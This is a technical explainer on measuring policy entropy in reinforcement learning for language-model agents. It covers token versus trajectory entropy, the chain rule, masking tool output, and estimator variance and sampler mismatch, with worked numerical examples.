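# Policy entropy in language-model reinforcement learning: measuring it, and correcting for trajectory length

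## Policies, tokens and entropy: the background

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the tokens (words or fragments of words) it could write next. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, a policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and the smallest action is writing one token. Entropy is high when many next tokens have a substantial probability and low when one or two have nearly all of it.

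People who train language models with reinforcement learning plot policy entropy alongside the reward throughout a run, and commonly read it as a sign of how confidently the model acts. This reading is roughly right for a single token. It is harder to justify for an agent that writes thousands of tokens over many exchanges with a website or a code interpreter, and harder still if "confident" means that the model has good reason to be sure.

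### From scores to a sampled token

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far (the context), the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 1, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

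Sampling temperature changes the token probabilities without changing the network. It is a number T that divides every logit before softmax is applied. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower T sharpens it and a higher T flattens it. In the toy example, the most likely token's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and drops to 0.47 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 1, which makes sampling useless for a training method that compares different attempts at the same problem. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, sampled at T = 1 when training models on mathematics.

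### Token entropy, in nats

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at one position:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The quantity −ln p is a token's surprisal, which is small for a likely token and large for a rare one. Entropy is the expected surprisal of a token drawn from the distribution. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Some authors use base 2 and report bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

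| Probabilities of four options | Entropy (nats) | Equally likely options with the same entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

The last column is *e* raised to the entropy, which is often easier to interpret than the entropy itself. The entropy in the middle row is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.250 + 0.691. Most of it comes from the three unlikely options, although their combined probability is only 0.3.

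A real vocabulary allows far larger values. A uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.5 nats, though averages from actual training runs can be near the bottom of that range. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors, reports a search agent whose entropy began at about 0.188, close to the third row of the table.

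Entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token sampled from it, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) points out. If the sampler draws one of the 0.1 options in the middle row, that token's surprisal is 2.30 nats, but the entropy at that position is still 0.94 nats. If the same token appears again later, the entropy there will generally be different, because the context has changed.

Measured entropy also depends on the temperature T. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* defines entropy with T inside the softmax, whereas Verma's short logging recipe applies softmax to the logits with no temperature term. The two agree only at T = 1, or where the software has already scaled the logits. The gap can be large, since the logits behind the middle row give 0.28 nats at T = 0.5 and 1.27 at T = 2. Entropy curves from two runs are comparable only if both are computed at the same temperature.

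### One training step

The most common training method in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt.

A step begins with the current policy sampling several responses, called rollouts, to one prompt (eight in the experiments of Sun and colleagues). A scorer then gives each rollout a reward. For a mathematics problem, the scorer can be a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0.

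Next comes the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some baseline. GRPO uses the group's own average as the baseline and divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation across the eight is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In practice, the formula includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal (*OR Else*, 2026). Every advantage is then zero, and the prompt provides no training signal about which response to prefer.

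Finally, the optimiser changes the network's weights so that tokens from responses with positive advantages become more probable in their contexts, and tokens from responses with negative advantages become less probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a completion, so a useful step and an irrelevant aside in the same correct answer are reinforced equally. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method GRPO is based on, instead trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from each point in the text. GRPO drops the critic, which saves memory and avoids the difficulty of training it well.

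A clipping rule limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the policy. The objective uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and Sun and colleagues set the limits on this ratio at 0.8 and 1.28. The objective therefore stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token in a good response once it has risen by 28%, and stops pushing down a token in a bad response once its probability has fallen by 20%. Standard GRPO also penalises drift from a fixed reference copy of the model, but Sun and colleagues omit this penalty. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

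### Why reinforcement learning rewards entropy

Probabilities sum to one, so making a successful option more likely makes the alternatives less likely. A learner only finds out about the options it tries, so if a better option's probability drops to nearly zero, the learner will almost never try it again and will not discover that it is better. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), methods of this family, left alone, tend to reduce the policy's uncertainty and may settle too early on a mediocre solution. As a remedy, Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried a variant that also maximised entropy and found it especially good on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the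 policy's entropy, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the training objective and reported better exploration. This added term is now known as an entropy bonus. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO often keeps entropy as an auxiliary bonus, while soft actor-critic makes it part of the main goal.

Entropy may help training in ways other than encouraging exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) built a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another, small enough to calculate the exact gradient without sampling. About a quarter of runs from random starting points ended at the lesser reward. When they added an entropy term and let it decay over training, none did. Because no actions were sampled, they attributed the gain to the shape of the objective, where entropy had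 turned a flat region into one with many uphill directions. In simulated robot control the benefit varied between environments, so I would not expect the grid result to carry over to language models unchanged. People who train language models have nonetheless adopted the practice of monitoring entropy, and they worry most about entropy collapse, a large fall in entropy after which the samples become nearly identical.

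### Trajectories with an environment in them

In the usual set-up for training on human feedback, an episode consists of one prompt and one completion. An agent's episode is longer. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) represent it as a task prompt followed by alternating model outputs and environment replies until the episode ends. The whole sequence is a trajectory, and each complete model response is a turn.

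*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses WebShop, a shopping task, as an example. In each turn, the model receives the current web page with its instructions and writes a text command, such as a search query or a click on the buy button. The environment carries out the command and returns the next page. In many agents, the model writes out some reasoning before the command, as in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026). The policy produces the turn token by token, but the environment responds only to the finished turn.

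The search-agent data that Ren and colleagues examined contained 16,323 turns in 2,048 trajectories, about eight per trajectory, with a single reward at the end of each trajectory. They also trained a critic to predict that reward. In the median trajectory, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions. This is some evidence that the turn is a natural unit of decision, though it comes from one training run and a learned predictor.

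The context contains tokens from the environment as well as those the policy wrote. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) states the convention that environment tokens receive no probability from the policy. A returned web page therefore contributes no token entropy of its own, however unpredictable it is, but it can change the entropy of what the model writes next. In pilot experiments with agents that used a search engine or a Python interpreter, *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that tool feedback introduced uncertainty, often more than the original question had.

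Entropy also varies within a turn. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) plotted token-by-token entropy for agents on SWE-Smith, a software-engineering dataset, and SimpleQA, a dataset of factual questions. Entropy tended to jump at the start of an action and decline as the action continued, and this pattern was clearer in the software tasks. A trajectory therefore has a long, uneven list of token entropies, and defining a single entropy for the whole trajectory requires further choices.

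### Three things called confidence

Papers on this subject often treat low entropy and confidence as synonyms. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes lower token entropy as higher confidence. Sun and colleagues call low-entropy responses confident, though they note that correct and incorrect responses alike vary in confidence. Treating the two as synonyms is harmless if "confidence" means a peaked distribution over next tokens, which entropy measures directly. But "confidence" also commonly means a settled choice of action or a justified belief that the action is right, and entropy measures neither directly.

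Suppose a shopping agent is about to click on one of two kettles. It gives each product name a probability of one half and is almost certain of every other token in the command. The entropy is 0.69 nats at one position and close to zero at the rest, yet the agent is equally likely to buy either kettle. Conversely, the agent might have high entropy over a dozen ways to open its reasoning and still click on the same kettle every time.

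One has to compare whole responses to see whether a choice is settled. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes one method, semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. With five samples, the result ranges from zero, when all agree, to 1.61 nats (2.32 bits), when no two do. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the same reason for using the measure, that token-level entropy may miss how much responses differ in meaning. The variation still comes from the tokens, since a policy with no entropy at any position would write the same text every time. But a small amount of entropy at each position is enough to make responses vary. If a response has 100 tokens and the most likely token at each position has a probability of 0.99, the chance of drawing the most likely token every time is only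 37%.

Whether a belief is justified depends on facts outside the distribution. The agent may give one kettle a probability of 0.97 and pick it in every sample, even if it costs more than the customer was willing to pay. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can produce nonsense at low entropy. It adds that models trained to decline unanswerable questions also write "I don't know" at low entropy, so entropy cannot separate an honest refusal from a confident correct answer.

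Reinforcement learning can make the meanings diverge further. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter Meta model, before and after GRPO training. The trained model gave its own responses higher probabilities, but the gap in probability between correct and incorrect responses narrowed. Its calibration, or how closely its confidence matched how often it was right, got worse. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage narrowed the gap even more.

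## Defining the entropy of a whole trajectory

A trajectory has one token entropy for every token the model wrote. One way to get a single figure for the whole trajectory is to apply Shannon entropy to complete texts instead of next tokens. The policy gives every possible text a probability p, so the entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible texts.

Nobody can compute that sum directly for a real model, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The chain rule for entropy makes the problem more manageable by relating the entropy of a whole text to token entropies, which can be calculated from the model's logits.

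### The chain rule for one response

Suppose a response consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, where the last token is the marker that ends the response. Its probability is a product:

π(y) = π(y₁) × π(y₂ | y₁) × … × π(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the surprisal of a response is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The entropy of the response is the average of this surprisal over responses drawn from the policy.

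Now fix the text up to some position and average over the tokens that could come next. The average surprisal there is the token entropy, by definition. Averaging over the possible earlier texts as well, and adding up the positions, gives the chain rule:

response entropy = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ]

Here Hₜ is the token entropy at position t, and E is the average over responses drawn from the policy. The entropy of the response distribution is the average of the summed token entropies over these responses, and the sum along any one sampled response generally differs from it.

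The length n varies between responses, and proofs handle this in two ways. *AEM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averages one position at a time, which works because the earlier tokens determine whether a response reaches position t. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) pads every response to the same maximum length with a special token. The padding adds no entropy because it is certain once a response has ended.

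The end marker has to count as a token because stopping is one of the policy's choices. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the policy's actions. A model that can only write "very" or stop, and that stops with probability 0.1 at each position, has an entropy of 0.325 nats at every position. It makes ten such choices on average, so the response entropy is 3.25 nats, all of it uncertainty about length. Leaving out the position where the marker appears would reduce the total to 2.93 nats.

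### Search or answer

Consider an agent that either answers at once or searches, each with probability 0.5. If it searches, it picks one of four queries with equal probability. The first choice has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and the choice of query has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The agent faces the second choice only half the time, so the chain rule gives:

0.693 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.386 nats

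Listing the outcomes confirms this. Answering at once has probability 0.5 and surprisal 0.693. Each of the four searches has probability 0.125 and surprisal 2.079. The average surprisal is 0.5 × 0.693 + 4 × 0.125 × 2.079, which is again 1.386.

Raising *e* to this entropy gives an effective number of trajectories, just as it gave an effective number of options for a single token. Here the result is 4. The agent has five possible trajectories, but one is much more likely than the rest, so the agent is as unpredictable as one choosing evenly among four.

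Suppose training raises the probability of searching to 0.8. The first choice is now more predictable, with an entropy of 0.500 nats. But the agent reaches the choice of query more often, so the total rises to 0.500 + 0.8 × 1.386, or 1.609 nats. All five trajectories now have probability 0.2, and the effective number of trajectories is 5. Trajectory entropy therefore depends on which contexts the policy reaches as well as on how peaked its distributions are. Wang and colleagues find the same two components in the gradient of the entropy, one from changes in the token distributions and one from changes in the contexts reached. They omit the second to simplify their analysis.

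Effective numbers are very large for text of realistic length. The search agent in Verma's account started with an entropy of about 0.188 nats per token. At that rate, 500 tokens would have a summed entropy of 94 nats, equivalent to about 7 × 10⁴⁰ equally likely texts. Many of these would presumably differ only in wording, since two paraphrases of the same plan count as two outcomes.

Rare long responses can also dominate the entropy. If a model gives one fixed reply 99% of the time and otherwise writes 1,000 tokens at 1 nat each, its entropy is about 10.06 nats. That corresponds to an effective number above 23,000, although 99 samples in 100 are identical. The effective number is a poor guide to variety in a case like this, but a good one when the probable trajectories have similar surprisals.

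Petrenko and colleagues average the trajectory entropy over the prompts in a training run. This average leaves out the uncertainty about which task the agent will receive. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the tasks' effective numbers. If one task has an effective number of 1 and another has 100, the combined figure is 10.

### From one turn to an episode

The same argument works with turns in place of tokens. Zhao and colleagues prove both levels in a single theorem. They write s for what the agent observes before a turn, and define the response entropy at s as the expected surprisal of the complete response. They define policy entropy as the expected sum of all token entropies over all turns of an episode. The theorem then has two parts:

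response entropy at s = E[sum of token entropies in the response]

policy entropy = E[sum of response entropies over the turns]

The first is the chain rule from above. The second averages over tasks and the episodes the policy produces on them, so a turn the agent rarely reaches contributes little.

The theorem assumes that the trajectories were sampled from the same policy whose entropies are summed. Training often breaks this assumption, because the optimiser may update the network several times on one batch of rollouts. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* calculates token entropy under the current training policy even when the text was sampled from an older version. This is a reasonable measure of the current policy's uncertainty in those contexts, but the expected sum is no longer the trajectory entropy of either version, because the current policy's entropies are averaged over contexts sampled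 from the older one.

### The environment's share

The environment's replies can be random too. Because environment tokens contribute no token entropy, the sum in the theorem leaves this randomness out.

Suppose the search engine returns one of two result pages at random, and the agent then copies the answer from the page it received. The second turn adds nothing to the policy's entropy, because the agent's answer is certain once it has seen the page, so the policy's total stays at 1.386 nats. The full record of the episode has nine possible versions, one with probability 0.5 and eight with probability 0.0625, and its entropy is 1.733 nats. The difference of 0.347 nats is the entropy of the page, 0.693, multiplied by the 0.5 probability of a search.

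Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this split in general, dividing the Shannon entropy of a sequence of states and actions into a part from the environment's transitions and a part from the policy's choices. They call the second part causal entropy. In a deterministic environment the first part is zero, so total entropy equals causal entropy. In a random environment, they advise against maximising the total, because that favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The example agent could increase its total entropy just by choosing a more erratic search engine. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy".

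Causal entropy conditions each action only on what came before it, because that is all the agent knew when it acted. A results page usually repeats the query at the top, so conditioning on all the pages, including later ones, would reveal which query the agent chose and make the entropy in the example zero. Gleave and Toyer use a version in which the current state contains everything relevant. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), which studies agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment, conditions on the whole history of states and actions. That version suits a language-model agent that has its full transcript in the context.

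In the older literature, Gleave and Toyer allow a discount factor that shrinks the contribution of later steps, which keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end. This discounting does not carry over, because the chain rule gives the joint entropy only when the factor is 1. Zhao and colleagues use this undiscounted form.

### Two quantities called policy entropy

Many papers on language-model training use "policy entropy" for a different quantity. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, define it as the average token entropy on the training data:

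policy entropy = E[(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n]

The formula differs from the chain rule only in dividing by n. The same formula appears in *No Free Lunch* (2025), *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the term even more narrowly, for the entropy at one token position.

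If every response had the same length, the two definitions would differ by a constant factor and their curves would have the same shape. When lengths vary, the curves can move in opposite directions, even for the search agent. Suppose each of the agent's choices takes one token and it writes nothing else, so answering takes one token and searching takes two.

| Definition | Searches with probability 0.5 | Searches with probability 0.8 |
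| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected sum of token entropies (nats) | 1.386 | 1.609 |
| Expected average of token entropies (nats per token) | 0.866 | 0.855 |

The sum rises because the agent's five trajectories become equally likely. The average falls slightly because the first choice, which occurs in every trajectory, becomes more predictable. A reader who sees that "policy entropy fell" needs to know which of the two rows the author plotted.

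Papers that prove results about the sum often switch to the average per token in their experiments. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected sum equals trajectory entropy, but they monitor the mean over generated tokens because it is less sensitive to response length. They state that the two are generally unequal when lengths vary. Their training method targets a mean of 0.5 nats, which would be a sum of 500 nats for a 1,000-token response. Petrenko and colleagues define policy entropy as the entropy of whole trajectories, but their training curves show average entropy per token. Zhao and colleagues divide each response's summed entropy by its token count to make it "scale-free", and use the result to adjust how strongly training reinforces that response. Their theorem does not apply to this normalised quantity, which they describe as a heuristic.

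Cui and colleagues also write that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning widely uses this kind of entropy as a regularisation term. That is true of the token entropies, but Gleave and Toyer define causal entropy as a sum over steps, without dividing by episode length. A result about maximising causal entropy therefore does not automatically hold for the average.

Other papers keep the token entropies as an ordered list instead of reducing them to one number. *EDIS* (2026) calls this list an "entropy trajectory" and uses it on the grounds that the pattern over time helps to distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, call it "trajectory-level entropy dynamics". To compare two responses of different lengths, they first interpolate the lists to a common length. This preserves the shape of the rise and fall but discards the difference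 in length, so the result cannot replace the entropy of the trajectory distribution, despite the similar name.

### Choosing the unit of action

There are several ways to divide an agent's text into actions. Dividing it into tokens or turns gives the same total entropy, by the chain rule, but the entropy of a single action measures uncertainty about either the next token or the whole next turn, depending on the division.

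| Unit | What its entropy measures | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Spread over next tokens, given all the text so far | Where could the text have gone another way? |
| Turn | Spread over complete responses, given the transcript so far | How varied is the model's next message, reasoning included? |
| Tool call | Spread over commands, whatever reasoning led to them | How settled is the agent's next move? |
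| Trajectory | Spread over everything the policy may write in an episode | How many different ways could the policy act over the whole task? |

Token entropies are the easiest to obtain and show where the uncertainty lies within a response. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses them to mark "decision points", positions where the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, and describes the model's commitment to a line of reasoning as uncertain there. However, the threshold can only detect that probability is spread over several tokens. A choice between "so" and "therefore" may be marked as easily as a choice between two methods of proof.

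For agents, Zhao and colleagues prefer the turn as the unit for measuring entropy, because the environment responds to turns. However, response entropy is harder to obtain. They acknowledge that calculating it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so any practical figure is an estimate or a proxy.

For a tool call, adding up the token entropies inside the command does not generally give the entropy of the command. Suppose the agent choosing between two kettles now reasons before it clicks. Its reasoning favours each kettle half the time, and it always clicks on the one it favoured. Given that reasoning, every token of the click is certain, so the token entropies inside the command add up to zero. But before the turn begins, each kettle has a probability of one half, so the entropy of the command is 0.693 nats.

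The chain rule accounts for the gap:

entropy of reasoning and command = entropy of reasoning + entropy of command given reasoning

The token entropies inside the command, averaged over samples, give only the last term. To measure how much the click itself varies, one can sample several complete turns from the same point and group them by command, much as semantic entropy groups answers by meaning.

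Turn entropy has the opposite problem, since it includes every variation in how the model words its reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the prompt lists the allowed actions and tells the model to reason step by step before picking one. If the list has 20 actions, the entropy of the choice is at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Two hundred tokens of reasoning at 0.188 nats each would have a total entropy of about 38 nats. Turn entropy could therefore fall by several nats solely because the reasoning became less varied, while the choice of action stayed as uncertain as before.

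## Estimating entropy from sampled trajectories

Trajectory entropy is an average over every trajectory the policy might produce, so in practice we estimate it by sampling rollouts and averaging a number computed from each. Most mistakes come from counting the wrong tokens or from computing probabilities with different settings from those used to generate the text.

### Which tokens count

Training software stores a trajectory as one row of tokens, with a mask that marks the ones to use. For entropy, the mask should keep every token the policy sampled, including its reasoning, tool calls, answer and the marker that ends each turn. It should drop prompts, tool outputs and the padding that makes all rows in a batch equally long. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) train agents that can run Python, search the web or zoom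 in on an image. They split each turn into thinking, an action and an observation, and only the first two come from the policy.

Failing to mask tool output raises no error, because the network produces a next-token distribution at every position, including those inside a web page. There, the distribution reflects how well the model could have predicted the page, not the agent's choices. If the model writes 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.2 nats, and a search tool returns 800 tokens at which the model's distribution averages 2 nats, the unmasked average is 1.64 nats instead of 0.2.

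| Calculation | Sum (nats) | Mean per token (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's tokens only | 40 | 0.20 |
| Tool output left in | 1,640 | 1.64 |
| Tool output set to zero but still counted in the mean | 40 | 0.04 |

If the tool returns 1,600 tokens instead, the second mean rises to 1.80 and the third falls to 0.02, although the model writes the same text. The third mistake is easy to make by multiplying by the mask and then calling an ordinary averaging function.

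The mask also has to line up with the logits. The logits at one position give the distribution for the next token, so the entropy for token t comes from the logits at position t − 1. If the mask is off by one, it drops the first token of every turn and includes the model's prediction of the first token of every tool output.

Some tokens in the model's own turn are not sampled. In *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the software cuts off the model's reasoning once a measure of uncertainty stops changing, then inserts a fixed sequence of tokens that closes the reasoning and opens the action. These tokens add nothing to the entropy of the agent as it ran, whatever the raw logits at those positions, so the mask should drop them. The agents in *T²PO* also see only the most recent turns of their history. Anyone recomputing the entropies has to supply that shortened context, or the distributions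 will be conditioned on prompts the model never received.

Both methods also select which rollouts they keep. Kang and colleagues restart some failed rollouts at their least confident tool calls, while Wang, Cui and colleagues regenerate a turn when its uncertainty is too similar to the previous turn's. Rollouts selected this way are not plain samples from the policy, so including them biases the entropy estimate. Kang and colleagues also allow three turns in training and five in evaluation, so summed entropies from the two settings are not directly comparable.

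### Entropy from the full vocabulary

At each remaining position, the entropy formula needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. A convenient version works directly from the logits z:

H = ln Σ eᶻ − Σ p z

For the logits 1.95, 0, 0 and 0 from the earlier example, this is 2.31 − 1.37, or 0.94 nats as before.

Calculating entropy from the logits is easy, but storing the logits can take a lot of memory. Wang, Cui and colleagues report a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens for the Qwen3 models. A response of 32,768 tokens, the limit Kang and colleagues set in evaluation, would have about five billion logits, which take up 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. Software can avoid storing all the logits at once by processing a few positions at a time and keeping only the entropies.

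Computing exact entropy can also require an extra pass through the network. Training systems commonly generate rollouts with an inference engine and compute gradients with a separate trainer. Kang and colleagues note that their inference engine returns each sampled token's probability with almost no extra computation, whereas full-vocabulary entropy requires either another pass in the trainer or having the engine return more data, which adds substantial overhead.

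### Two estimators of the same quantity

One estimator, which takes less compute, adds up the surprisals of the sampled tokens. The other adds up the exact token entropies at each position in the rollout. *Efficient Entropy for Policy Gradient with Multidimensional Action Space* (Zhang, Vuong and colleagues, 2018) calls the first "crude" and the second "smoothed". The second is now usually called a Rao-Blackwell estimator, after a theorem about reducing variance by replacing a random quantity with its conditional average.

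A rollout's summed surprisal and its summed token entropy are both unbiased estimates of trajectory entropy, meaning that their average over many rollouts equals it. For surprisal, this is the definition of entropy. For token entropy, *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves it by using the chain rule to replace each token's surprisal with its average, the token entropy. The proof requires a finite entropy and rollouts sampled at random from the same policy whose token entropies are summed.

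Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, breaks the second condition. When the search agent from the previous section searches with probability 0.8, a greedy rollout always searches, so its token entropies add up to 0.500 + 1.386, or 1.887 nats, while the true figure is 1.609. Zhang and colleagues describe this greedy version as biased but free of variance, so repeating the measurement will not reveal the error.

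Summing the exact entropy at each token usually gives a less variable estimate than summing the surprisals of the sampled tokens, because exact entropy averages over every possible next token. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each drawn from the distribution 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 regardless of context. The exact entropies add up to 94.0 nats in every rollout. The summed surprisal also averages 94.0 nats, but its standard deviation is 8.9 nats for one rollout and 3.2 for the mean of eight.

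In real text the entropies depend on the context, so the exact version varies as well. Three versions of the search agent show what can happen:

| Agent | True entropy (nats) | Standard deviation of surprisal | Standard deviation of exact version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches with probability 0.5, four equally likely queries | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Searches with probability 0.5, query probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.163 | 0.787 | 0.470 |
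| Searches with probability 0.8, four equally likely queries | 1.609 | 0 | 0.555 |

The second agent is the ordinary case, where surprisal needs about 2.8 times as many rollouts as the exact version for the same precision. Surprisal is better for the third agent because all five of its trajectories have probability 0.2, so every rollout has a surprisal of 1.609 nats. The exact version varies, giving 0.500 nats when the agent answers at once and 1.887 nats when it searches.

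Researchers disagree about whether the exact version can have the higher variance. Zhang and colleagues say that counterexamples exist but don't give one. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, argue that it never does. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state the same as a theorem for KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The third agent is a counterexample, so Zhang and colleagues are right. It also contradicts the KL theorem if an immediate answer is followed by a fixed second token, so that all responses have the same length. The divergence from a uniform distribution over texts of that length is a constant minus the entropy, so each KL estimator is that constant minus the matching entropy estimator and has the same variance.

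The usual guarantee applies when the whole estimate is averaged given a single piece of information, but here each position is averaged given a different prefix. For the third agent, answering is surprising but leads to no further uncertainty, while searching is unsurprising but leads to a lot. These two effects cancel in the surprisal, and averaging out the first choice removes that cancellation.

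Such strong cancellation is probably rare in long text, and the exact version was less noisy in a test by Amini and colleagues. They drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one sample per estimate, the standard deviation of the KL estimate was 0.16 for the sampled version and 0.11 for the exact one, so the exact version needed about half as many samples for the same precision. Ahmed and Singh found that two to four rollouts gave very stable entropy estimates, but they were estimating entropy over a short stretch of upcoming text, as little as four tokens in one experiment. Their figure may be too low for an agent's whole trajectory.

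The remaining variation comes mostly from which task a rollout starts from and which contexts it reaches. Error bars should therefore be calculated with prompts as the independent units. A batch of 64 prompts with eight rollouts each has only 64 independent units, even if it contains a million tokens.

### What moves the number while the model stays fixed

Sampling settings can change measured entropy as much as training does. The background section covers only the effect of temperature, but evaluation often changes several settings at once. Kang and colleagues train at temperature 1, then evaluate at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

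Under those evaluation settings, the entropy of the distribution 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 falls from 0.94 nats to zero with no change to the weights. The temperature raises the most likely token's probability to 0.84, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.8, so top-p removes the other three tokens.

If the sampler truncates the distribution and the trainer does not, they use different versions of it, which are easy to confuse. For the same distribution at temperature 1 with top-k 2, the sampler draws from probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125.

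| Calculation | Result (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy of the full distribution | 0.94 |
| Entropy of the truncated distribution | 0.38 |
| Average surprisal of truncated samples, scored with the full distribution | 0.60 |

The first two are valid measurements of the entropy of two different distributions, the model's full distribution and the truncated one the sampler draws from. The third is not the entropy of either. It exceeds the second by −ln 0.8, or 0.22, because the tokens that survived truncation had a combined probability of 0.8. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this mismatch, in which the inference engine records truncated log-probabilities and the trainer recomputes full ones.

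Mismatched settings are common enough to check for. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and published recipes and found that seven of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler trained with an uncorrected mismatch. The mismatch can also change what the model learns. In a 300-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose sampler used top-k 512 and top-p 0.95, entropy over the last 20 steps was 3.63. It was 0.69 in a run without top-p truncation and 0.54 in a run where the trainer rescaled its probabilities to match the sampler. Each run trained a separate model, so the gap is not just a measurement error.

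There are two straightforward fixes. The trainer can apply the sampler's temperature and truncation before computing probabilities, or the sampler can leave truncation off. *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses the second, sampling with temperature 1, top-p 1 and no top-k limit. This is the simpler choice for estimating the entropy of the model itself.

Logs that keep only the top tokens create a similar problem. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), the inference engine typically stores at most 20 probabilities out of about 100,000, plus the total left over. A leftover probability r adds at least −r ln r to the entropy, if one token has all of it, and at most r ln(N/r), if N unseen tokens share it equally. With r = 0.01 and N = 100,000, the contribution is between 0.05 and 0.16 nats. This can be a large share of the total, since Verma's search agent started training at only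 0.188 nats per token. Rescaling the top 20 probabilities to add up to one hides the uncertainty in this contribution. The leftover probability can also change during a run. *VERPO* (2026) tracked the retained share over the first 200 steps of five training runs and found that it was not uniformly high.

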